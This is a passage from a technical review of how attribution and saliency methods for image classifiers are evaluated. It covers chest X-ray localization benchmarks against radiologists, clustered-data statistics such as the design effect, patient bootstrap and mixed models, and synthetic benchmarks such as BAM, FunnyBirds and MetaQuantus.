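| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |
| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Gradients | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
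| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Integrated Gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |

No method passed all four criteria on either dataset. If we had averaged each method's ranks, XRAI's good localization could have made up for its failure on the second criterion. With pass marks it can't, and adding a ninth method wouldn't change any of the results above.

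The average annotation is a fixed map of where the disease usually appears. For localization, it is harder to beat than random scores or an edge detector, because lung disease tends to appear in the same places. On pneumonia, it scored 0.465, more than seven of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM, even though it ignores the X-ray. Only XRAI scored higher, with 0.519, and smoothed Integrated Gradients came last with 0.160. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 and the average annotation 0.142.

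Arun and colleagues also trained networks on the annotations themselves. A U-Net, which outlines regions, scored 0.404 on pneumothorax, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, scored 0.596 on pneumonia. Both scored significantly higher than every attribution method. This is expected because the classifiers were trained without these annotations, but it matters to anyone choosing software. The U-Net also classified X-rays about as well as InceptionV3 (an area under the ROC curve of 0.893 against 0.889), but training it required outlines for 1,931 X-rays.

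### Narrow passes and narrow failures

A "fail" in the table means that a method was either significantly worse than the average annotation or not significantly different from it. On pneumothorax, four methods were significantly worse, while Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation weren't significantly different.

Some margins are also tiny. In the randomization test on pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, and guided backpropagation passed with 0.355 against 0.359. Plain gradients failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Each limit is an average over only 50 random pairs of maps. If the reported spread of 0.106 for Grad-CAM is the standard deviation between pairs, its limit has a standard error of 0.015, three times the margin, so a different 50 pairs could have reversed Grad-CAM's result.

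The criteria can also conflict. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps from the trained network had a similarity of 0.814 to its maps from the randomized network, but only 0.643 to those from a second trained network. XRAI's regions depend on the X-ray rather than the network, which may explain part of its good repeatability as well as its failure in the randomization test. The weights still affect XRAI's maps, which localized both diseases significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, however, localized pneumonia better with random weights.

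Repeatability and reproducibility are the hardest of the four criteria to justify, because two networks may use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires explanations to agree across models, though they consider some agreement desirable. The limit of 0.5 is simply the middle of the scale. Two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976, perhaps partly because most of a U-Net's output is blank when the pneumothorax is small.

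### Radiologists as the comparison

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well radiologists locate ten findings on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. The findings range from an enlarged heart to support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and their agreement with the first two is the human benchmark. The figures below are from the revised preprint of July 2022.

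They tested seven attribution methods, and Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally did best. To calculate the IoU, they cut each map at the threshold that best separates its scores into a high and a low group. A second set of thresholds, tuned on other X-rays, led to the same conclusions. They also calculated the hit rate, the pointing game with the outline as the target. They did the same for radiologists, who marked the most representative point of each finding.

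Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The results varied a lot by finding:

- Lung lesions had the largest gap, with an IoU 76.2% lower and a hit rate 65.9% lower.
- For support devices, the network classified very well (area under the ROC curve 0.969), yet Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357.
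- For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. It was also significantly higher for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

The consolidation result doesn't show that Grad-CAM finds consolidation better than a radiologist. The radiologists' hit rate on consolidation was only 0.51, so they often disagreed about where it was. A broad blob can also overlap more with one radiologist's outline than another radiologist's narrower outline does. By hit rate, Grad-CAM wasn't significantly better than the radiologists on any finding.

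These comparisons cover only X-rays on which the network correctly detected the finding. The radiologists knew which findings were present, so counting the network's misses would have penalised Grad-CAM for classification errors. When Saporta and colleagues included the errors, the number of findings for which Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU rose from five to seven.

Radiologists' gaze can also serve as the human standard, instead of outlines. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked. On one metric, Grad-CAM agreed with the gaze about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. This was a "shuffled" metric, which gives little credit for marking places where people look on every X-ray. The average annotation serves a similar purpose for outlines.

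### Small and complicated findings

Saporta and colleagues used linear regressions to relate Grad-CAM's IoU to the shape of each finding, with one feature at a time:

| Feature | Change in IoU | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size, as a share of the X-ray | +0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation (length divided by width) | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irregularity (share of the enclosing rectangle left empty) | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
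| Number of separate areas | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.009 |

The preprint describes the features as being in standard deviations in one place, and as running from 0 for the smallest value to 1 for the largest in another. Only the second is possible with a coefficient of 0.57. If the features were in standard deviations, the coefficient couldn't exceed the standard deviation of the IoU, which is at most 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1. The IoU on the fitted line is therefore 0.57 higher for the largest finding than for the smallest.

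Part of this is due to geometry, since any blob overlaps more easily with a large target. Comparing Grad-CAM with the radiologists helps account for this, because they face the same targets. Their lead over Grad-CAM was also larger for small, elongated and irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the reason. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell in the 14 × 14 grid is about 140 pixels wide, far wider than a catheter.

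The regressions can't separate shape from the type of finding. Enlarged hearts are big and compact, while tubes are thin and long, so the effect of elongation may partly reflect a difference between hearts and tubes. Fitting the regression within each finding would help separate the two.

### Several X-rays of one patient

An X-ray with several findings appears several times in these regressions, and some patients have more than one X-ray. The usual formulas for confidence intervals treat these observations as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.

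The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each patient has $m$ images and the scores of two images from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If a study has 600 images, three per patient, and the correlation between images of the same patient is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 600 images then carry as much information as 300 independent ones, and the true standard error is √2 = 1.41 times the one calculated by treating all the images as independent. The effective sample size would be 600 if the correlation were 0, and 200, the number of patients, if it were 1.

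For a paired comparison, $\rho$ is the correlation between the score differences, not between the scores. When a patient's X-rays are hard for both methods, the scores become more correlated but the differences may not, so the loss may be smaller than one calculated from the raw scores.

If patients have different numbers of images, $m$ is an average weighted by each patient's number of images. In Saporta and colleagues' test set, if nobody had more than two X-rays, 168 patients had two and 332 had one. The weighted average is then 1.5, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 1.25, so the confidence intervals should be about 12% wider. The interval for Grad-CAM's shortfall in IoU would go from 18–35% to about 17–36%, which is not an important change.

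### Resampling patients

A bootstrap can take the grouping into account without a formula or an estimate of $\rho$. To compare methods A and B on 600 images from 200 patients:

1. Calculate the difference A − B for every image.
2. Draw 200 patients at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients come up several times and others not at all.
3. Take all the images of each drawn patient. If a patient came up twice, include their images twice.
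4. Calculate the mean difference over these images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and sort the means.
6. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

Drawing single images in step 2 would treat images from the same patient as unrelated. If each patient's three images had identical differences, the resulting interval would be too narrow by a factor of √3.

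Saporta and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples, and they rightly resampled the difference when measuring the gap to the radiologists. They don't mention resampling by patient, so they probably resampled individual X-rays. Any bootstrap also works poorly with very few cases, and their analysis of the network's confidence included only 11 X-rays for pneumothorax.

### What a mixed-effects model does

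A linear mixed-effects model describes the grouping with an equation. For the score $s$ of method $j$ on image $i$ of patient $p$, a suitable model is

$$s_{pij} = \mu + \beta_j + u_p + v_{pi} + w_{pj} + \varepsilon_{pij}$$

The overall mean is $\mu$, and $\beta_j$ is how far method $j$ lies above or below it. These are the fixed effects, which the researcher wants to know. The others are random effects, modeled as draws from normal distributions whose spreads are estimated from the data. Of these, $u_p$ accounts for patients that are hard for every method, $v_{pi}$ for images that are hard for every method, and $w_{pj}$ for patients that suit one method better than another. The remaining variation, $\varepsilon_{pij}$, is noise.

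When two methods run on the same images, $u_p$ and $v_{pi}$ cancel out of the difference, but $w_{pj}$ doesn't. A model that includes only $u_p$ therefore treats the differences on one patient's images as independent, even though it has a patient effect.

Arun and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, followed by Tukey's correction for multiple pairwise comparisons. They don't state which random effects it contained or how many patients the X-rays came from, but we can estimate how strong the grouping of X-rays by patient would have to be to overturn their results. If the ± values in the paper are standard deviations between X-rays, XRAI's lead over the average annotation on pneumothorax is about 4.6 standard errors, even when the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated. Only a design effect above 5 would make that lead insignificant. Plain gradients were worse than the average annotation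 (p = 0.028), but if the model ignored the grouping, a design effect of 1.3 would be enough to raise that p-value above 0.05.

### A newer network on the same X-rays

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, returned to Saporta and colleagues' test set. Their network cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. The patch scores are the map, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. They compared it with Grad-CAM on an ordinary network, EfficientNetV2-S, which classified the ten findings equally well. In the "scaled" version, they multiplied the patch scores by the network's probability for the finding. The table shows the hit rates:

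| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Patches, raw | Patches, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.493 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.490 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.464 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.648 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.419 |
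| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.281 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.466 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 | 0.498 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.409 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.471 |

The raw patches have the best mean of the automatic methods, but they beat Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings, while the scaled patches beat it on nine. The mean gives every finding the same weight, although pneumothorax has so few cases that its 95% bootstrap interval for the raw patches runs from 0.50 to 1.00. Without pneumothorax, the scaled patches have the higher mean, 0.468 to 0.451.

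The gap between the two versions is odd. Scaling multiplies all the patch scores for one finding on one X-ray by the same positive number, so it can't move the highest point. The method can also average maps from slightly shifted copies of the X-ray, which could move that point a little, but hardly enough to lower the result for support devices from 0.668 to 0.409.

The ranking by IoU depends on which X-rays are included. Grad-CAM++ came first on X-rays where the finding was present and the map marked an area, with 0.238 against 0.168 for the scaled patches. The scaled patches led by 0.069 to 0.054 when Wienholt and colleagues included false alarms and misses in the average. A false alarm or a miss always has an IoU of 0, so this average depends heavily on how often a method marks something when it should. Wienholt and colleagues consider it more relevant to clinical practice, which is reasonable,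 but it mixes detection with localization.

Each hit rate has a bootstrap interval, but there are no paired tests and no mention of resampling patients. The comparison changes the network along with the attribution method, so a higher hit rate could come from a more faithful map or from a network that relies on more relevant parts of the image.

### A faithful map of a shortcut

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a low localization score can come from a network that uses the wrong evidence, from a map that misrepresents the network, or from both. In the first case, the map accurately shows what the network used. In the second, developers might reject a sound network because of a bad map.

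The same objection arose with the car recognised by the road under it, where a correct map scores badly. Wienholt and colleagues add a thought experiment in which an incorrect map beats a correct one. Suppose a network detects fractures only by the marker "R" (for the patient's right side), which appears on every X-ray with a fracture and on no other. Method A always highlights the marker, so it never hits a fracture. Method B highlights random bones and scores better because it sometimes hits one.

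Earlier studies that they cite found that some networks did take such shortcuts, using these markers to detect pneumonia and COVID-19. Arun and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a pneumothorax and which lie mostly outside its outline. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, the network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four methods shown highlighted the chest tube. Those maps reveal the error, but an overlap score would not count that in their favor.

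Even if a network uses no shortcut, the radiologists' outline may be the wrong target. Radiologists outline the whole enlarged heart, while a network may need only the edges to estimate its size. This could explain part of the gap between 0.972 and 0.376 in the table.

Metrics based on the network's output can also give a different ranking. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) kept only the highest-scoring parts of chest X-rays and measured the network's prediction. XRAI scored 0.610 and Grad-CAM 0.594, both below the 0.683 of a random mask. The paper advises caution with this metric because its ranking disagrees with how focused the maps look, but this is a weak argument because a focused map can still be wrong. Another reason for caution is that the scattered pixels of a random mask may have an unfair advantage, as they may have had on the plant leaves.

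In a clinic, though, the map often has to show where the disease is. If software displays a coloured patch next to the word "pneumothorax", doctors will take the patch as the place to look. A map that marks the chest tube then misleads them, even if the network did rely on the tube, and it doesn't matter to the patient whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. Arun and colleagues chose their metric because clinical studies already used the maps to locate disease.

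The reply is convincing for software meant to show where the disease is, but it also weakens the case for using attribution methods there at all. Their advantage is that they need no annotations for training. Where annotations exist, developers can train a network on them instead, and such a network outperformed the attribution methods on both of Arun and colleagues' datasets. A developer looking for shortcuts, however, needs the map that marks the chest tube, and could discard it by choosing a method for its overlap with radiologists' outlines.

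## Checking the metrics on images with a known answer

A significance test on a metric's scores doesn't show whether the metric measures faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, an edge detector beat four attribution methods in one deletion order, even though its output doesn't depend on the network. Testing ten times as many images would have lowered the p-value without making the edge detector any more faithful.

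This objection holds for claims about faithfulness, but not for narrower claims. A significance test can support the claim that the class probability falls faster with one method than with another when grey replaces the top-ranked pixels, even if the metric is a poor measure of faithfulness. Concluding that the method is more faithful requires further evidence.

That evidence concerns validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is only consistency, so a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue that one can study reliability without true maps, by repeating a measurement under controlled changes, but can't establish validity without them. Researchers have tried to gather partial evidence of validity with checks that any sensible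 method should pass, and with images built so that part of the answer is known.

### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

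Gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly when layers were randomized, while Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers were random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the comparison. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the scores kept their signs, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

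Whether a method passes the weight test also depends on the pass mark. Arun and colleagues set their own limit for similarity in their test on chest X-rays, and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both passed. Hedström and colleagues also cite four papers that found confounding factors in the weight test.

A method clearly fails the check if its map stays the same after random numbers replace the network's weights, because such a map can't show a developer what the network had learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a method that gave every network new random scores would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues present the checks as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

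### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built BAM, a dataset in which the relative importance of an object is known. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

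Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Greying out the scenes had the opposite effect. The objects therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, even though nobody knows how much each pixel matters to either.

Their three scores all use the average attribution inside the object's outline, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1:

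- The model contrast score is this average for the object network minus the average for the scene network. It should be large.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region gets a lower score with the object than with the original scene behind it.
- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch, adjusted until adding it hardly changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's average by less than 10%.

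A map of random scores shows why using only one of these metrics isn't enough. Its model contrast score would be about 0 and its input dependence rate about 50%, but its input independence rate would be close to 100%, because the average of thousands of random numbers barely varies from one draw to the next.

Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Simple gradients did well on the two rates but had a low model contrast score, which SmoothGrad improved. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like patch much more attribution in over 80% of images, although it had almost no effect on the output. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which score matters for the application.

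The input dependence rate has a less certain basis than the model contrast score. When Yang and Kim removed the object, the scene network became more confident on 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. Its confidence stayed about the same on the rest, so it isn't clear that the object should get the lower score in those images, and a faithful method might not reach 100%.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance of an object gradually. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class (bamboo forest) for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene, until it is useless when dogs appear in every class. But the measured importance fell in a single step. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared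 in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. Yang and Kim rightly compared the attribution methods with these measured drops, since the design alone would have suggested a smooth decline.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered cartoon-like birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can render the same bird with any of these parts removed. Half of the training images could have parts missing, so a bird without a beak is similar to images the network was trained on. This avoids the usual problem with masking rules.

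The benchmark has three main scores, all from 0 to 1:

- Completeness checks whether the parts marked as important are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction survives when only they remain, and whether it changes without them. The average of these checks is then averaged with a score for leaving irrelevant parts and background objects unmarked, so marking everything doesn't pay.
- Correctness compares the attribution of each part with the drop in the class score when that part is missing. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two, the score for an image is $(1 + \rho)/2$.
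- Contrastivity takes two other species that share different parts with the bird, and checks whether the map for each species highlights the parts belonging to it.

The table shows the results for five methods on a ResNet-50:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
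| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The correctness scores look better than they are because random attributions would get 0.5. Grad-CAM's 0.55 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10. The best of the 24 combinations of method and network, RISE on a Vision Transformer, has a correlation of 0.58. Hesse and colleagues name correctness as a weakness of every method they tested.

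LIME ties for first place on completeness but comes last on the mean score. Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, which left two of its scores undefined, and they entered both as zero. But a correctness of 0 corresponds to a correlation of −1, as if LIME had ranked the parts in exactly the reverse order on every image. Replacing both zeros with 0.5, the result of guessing, would raise LIME's mean to 0.62, level with RISE. LIME's linear model has a coefficient for every patch, so a version that used those coefficients could have been scored properly. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods.

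More test images wouldn't add much precision here. Using 2,500 bird images instead of 500 changed the mean score by at most 0.009, while training the network a second time changed it by up to 0.039. On VGG16, Grad-CAM scores 0.86 and Integrated Gradients 0.85, and a second training run could easily reverse that order.

The "known" importance in FunnyBirds is also an approximation. Removing one part at a time works if each part contributes separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and point out that an attribution map makes a similar simplification because it gives each feature a separate score.

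### Mosaics with a predictable result

Fresz and colleagues tested their mosaic metrics on two sets of images for which they could predict the outcome. One set combined tabby cats with sports cars, which a network should separate easily. The other combined Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike to most people. The researchers expected nearly perfect scores on the first set and nearly random ones on the second.

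The share of positive attribution on the right photographs was indeed much higher for cats and cars. Krippendorff's alpha for this metric on a ResNet-50 was 0.88 for these mosaics and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet. This is some evidence that the metric is valid, because a metric that gave the mountain dogs equally high scores would be suspect. The evidence is limited, though, because Integrated Gradients stayed close to random on most of the metrics even for cats and cars. Scores also fall when the network can't tell the classes apart, so Fresz and colleagues insist on reading them together with the network's accuracy.

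They also describe a regress in which researchers use attribution methods to check networks, metrics to check the methods, and reliability tests to check the metrics, with no ground truth at any level.

### Scoring the metrics themselves

Hedström and colleagues turned the last of these steps into a procedure called MetaQuantus. It adds noise to the image or the network's weights and counts the change as minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. After minor changes, a good metric should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. After disruptive changes, its scores should be different, and worse. MetaQuantus rates the metric from 0 to 1 on each of these four expectations and averages the ratings.

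The table shows five of the ten metrics they tested on ImageNet, averaged over noise in the image and noise in the weights. Pixel flipping is a form of deletion:

| Metric | Minor: similar scores | Minor: same ranking | Disruptive: different scores | Disruptive: worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
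| Entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In the ImageNet test, faithfulness correlation kept a method's rank at a rate of 0.34, even though the noise was too weak to change the prediction. That is no better than chance, because the test compared only three attribution methods. The pointing game has the opposite problem. Its results hardly change under disruption, which Hedström and colleagues suspect is due to the size of the annotated objects.

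The column for similar scores is hard to interpret because it contains average p-values from Wilcoxon tests. If noise has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a good metric would normally get 0.5, not 1. The pointing game probably exceeds 0.5 because most of its hits and misses don't change. Entropy gets only 0.20 although it always ranks the methods the same way. A tiny shift in the same direction on most images would be enough to cause this.

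It is also debatable whether scores should get worse after a disruptive change. A map can be perfectly faithful to a network with ruined weights. A valid faithfulness metric should then give the map a high score, but MetaQuantus would rate the metric lower for doing so.

### A random map that wins on robustness

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied MetaQuantus to ten metrics on three datasets of satellite and aerial images. The two robustness metrics had the highest overall scores, with 0.79 for the local Lipschitz estimate and 0.68 for Average Sensitivity, which is like Max-Sensitivity but averages the changes in the map. Klotz and colleagues recommend robustness and randomization metrics for their reliability.

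They also scored a random map alongside five attribution methods. The table shows two of the recommended metrics, with scores converted so that higher is better. Random Logit compares the maps for two different classes and rewards maps that differ:

| Dataset | Average Sensitivity, random map | Average Sensitivity, best method | Random Logit, random map | Random Logit, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
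| BigEarthNet | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| DeepGlobe | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The random map beat every method on Average Sensitivity for two datasets and on Random Logit for all three. It even beat LIME on every dataset on the local Lipschitz estimate, the most reliable of the ten metrics. Klotz and colleagues explain that uniform random scores do well on Average Sensitivity because they are stable on average. They regard the Random Logit result as a limitation of that metric but still consider the metric useful for spotting methods that ignore the network. They also warn that reliability doesn't imply validity, and their results are a good reason to give that warning more weight than the recommendation.

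### When the network is to blame

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness metrics have another validity problem because they can measure a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. If a small change to the image greatly changes the network's output, a faithful map should change as well, but a robustness metric would penalise it for doing so. Such large changes in output aren't rare. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images.

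They trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. The usual sensitivity metric ranked the attribution methods differently on the good and bad networks. Integrated Gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last.

Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares maps only between images that the network treats alike. For each image $x$, they trained a generator to make similar images $\tilde{x}$ with the same predicted class and a class score within a limit $\delta$ of the original. The metric is the average distance between the maps:

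$$OSR(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2\right]$$

Here $g$ is the attribution method, and lower scores are better. This metric ranked the methods in the same order on the good and the bad networks.

The criticism of the old metrics is convincing, but the stable order doesn't show that the new one is valid. As with Max-Sensitivity, a constant map would get a perfect score of 0. The formula also depends on scale, so a method could halve its result by halving all its attributions. Such differences in scale could also keep the order stable. The limit of 5 in their examples is generous, because if only the predicted class's score changes, a difference of 5 before conversion to probabilities changes its odds by a factor of about 150. Two images can also get the same class score for different reasons, in which case their maps should differ. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad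 was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness, so a method with a good robustness score still needs a faithfulness test.

### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Critics can object that results on built datasets may not show how a method will behave on photographs or X-rays. Yang and Kim concede that there is "no guarantee" that the results carry over, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

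BAM and FunnyBirds give a reason for doubt, since their results conflict. Both tested Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM did better on all three BAM scores, and Integrated Gradients did better on all three FunnyBirds scores. One likely reason is that BAM's objects are scaled to between a third and a half of the scene, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid, while a bird's beak or eyes are small. Another is that Yang and Kim discarded negative attributions for BAM. These seem to help Integrated Gradients on FunnyBirds, since taking absolute values there lowered its contrastivity from 0.98 to 0.86. Neither test is just an easier version of the other, so a method that fails one won't necessarily fail on a different kind of photograph.

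Hedström and colleagues point out that in any dataset with supposedly known explanations, the network may not use what the designer intended. For example, if a designer pastes in a dog as the only clue, the network may learn to recognise the edge left by the pasting. Both benchmarks partly address this problem by measuring what happens when an object or part is removed. Hesse and colleagues also confirmed that networks can do no better than guess when all five parts are missing, so the background doesn't reveal the species. These measurements show that the network needs something in the region, but not which pixels it needs.

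The reply therefore limits what built images can show, but they are still useful. If a method highlights a patch that measurably has almost no effect on the output, the method is wrong about that network, whether or not the image looks realistic. A high score is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the size of the parts, how negative scores are treated or how the benchmark fills in missing results.

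## What the studies share and a protocol for a sound comparison

Eight of the main studies differ in what they varied, what they counted as one observation and how they combined their metrics:

| Study | What varied | Unit of analysis | Test or measure | Effect size | Combining metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Metric, deletion order, masking rule | Image | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement between images | Kept separate |
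| Gevaert and colleagues | Dataset (each with its own network), metric | Image | Wilcoxon test, later paired t-test | Scaled difference, win rate | Kept separate after dropping some |
| Klein and colleagues | Kind of data, dataset, network, metric | Metric | Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test | Difference in ranks | Average rank within each of three properties |
| Duan and colleagues | Network, dataset, deletion order | Test case | Spearman's correlation | Meta-Rank | One score from 26 rankings |
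| Nishankar and colleagues | Network | Network | Friedman and Nemenyi tests | Difference in average rank | Kept separate |
| Aksoy | Threshold | Image | Wilcoxon test with Holm correction | Median difference | One metric, averaged over thresholds |
| Arun and colleagues | Disease, criterion | X-ray | Mixed-effects model | Difference from the average annotation | Pass or fail on four criteria |
| Saporta and colleagues | Finding | X-ray | Bootstrap intervals | Percentage gap to radiologists | Kept separate |

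No attribution method ranks first on every metric. Even Expected Gradients, which leads LATEC's image results for faithfulness and robustness, ranks last for complexity. A single metric can also mislead, as when an edge detector scored best on one deletion test.

The studies disagree about which metrics to use. Gevaert and colleagues dropped metrics that ranked the methods differently from image to image, while Klein and colleagues included 20 metrics. A biased metric can still rank methods consistently, and near-duplicate metrics distort an average. It is therefore safer to choose metrics for what they measure, before seeing any ranking, and to group similar ones.

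The studies also disagree about whether to rank the methods. Duan and colleagues combined their results into one score per method, while Arun and colleagues only reported which criteria each method passed. A single ranking makes most sense for a developer with a particular task.

Studies that use images as the unit of analysis support different claims from studies that use networks, so the two choices don't really conflict. Few benchmarks can support claims about networks. Of the six earlier benchmarks that Nishankar and colleagues list, only FunnyBirds tested both convolutional networks and Transformers, and none covered more than two of faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and computing time. Their list omits LATEC, which covered three of these five criteria on both kinds of network.

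### Two papers from 2026

*Learn to Rank* introduces AHA, a method that trains a second network to produce attribution maps for a given classifier. The training directly optimises smoothed versions of deletion and insertion, which are also the paper's main metrics. This gives AHA an advantage on those metrics over methods such as Grad-CAM, which don't optimise them. Two of the eight metric columns in the main tables are differences between other columns.

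The paper also evaluates the methods under a second protocol, taken from a rival method called MDA, which searches for the best order of image patches separately for each image. Another rival, TIS, removes subsets of patches and measures the effect. The table shows insertion minus deletion (higher is better) for the same Vision Transformer under both protocols:

| Method | 50,000 images, average of three masking rules | 5,000 high-confidence images, blur for insertion and black for deletion |
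|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.756 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 |
| AHA without refinement | 0.473 | 0.716 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 |

TIS drops from second place to last. The images and the masking rules changed together, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. On a different metric, MAS, which also uses the size of the attribution scores, MDA beats unrefined AHA 0.497 to 0.471.

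The choice of masking rule also matters for deletion alone. Averaged over the three rules, unrefined AHA scores 0.1381 and TIS scores 0.1420 (lower is better). In the appendix, AHA leads by 0.0010 with black, 0.0004 with the mean colour and 0.0104 with a blur, so the blur accounts for almost nine tenths of the average lead. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error would be 0.0009 even with 50,000 images, and the first two leads could be due to chance. The paper reports no intervals or paired tests to check this.

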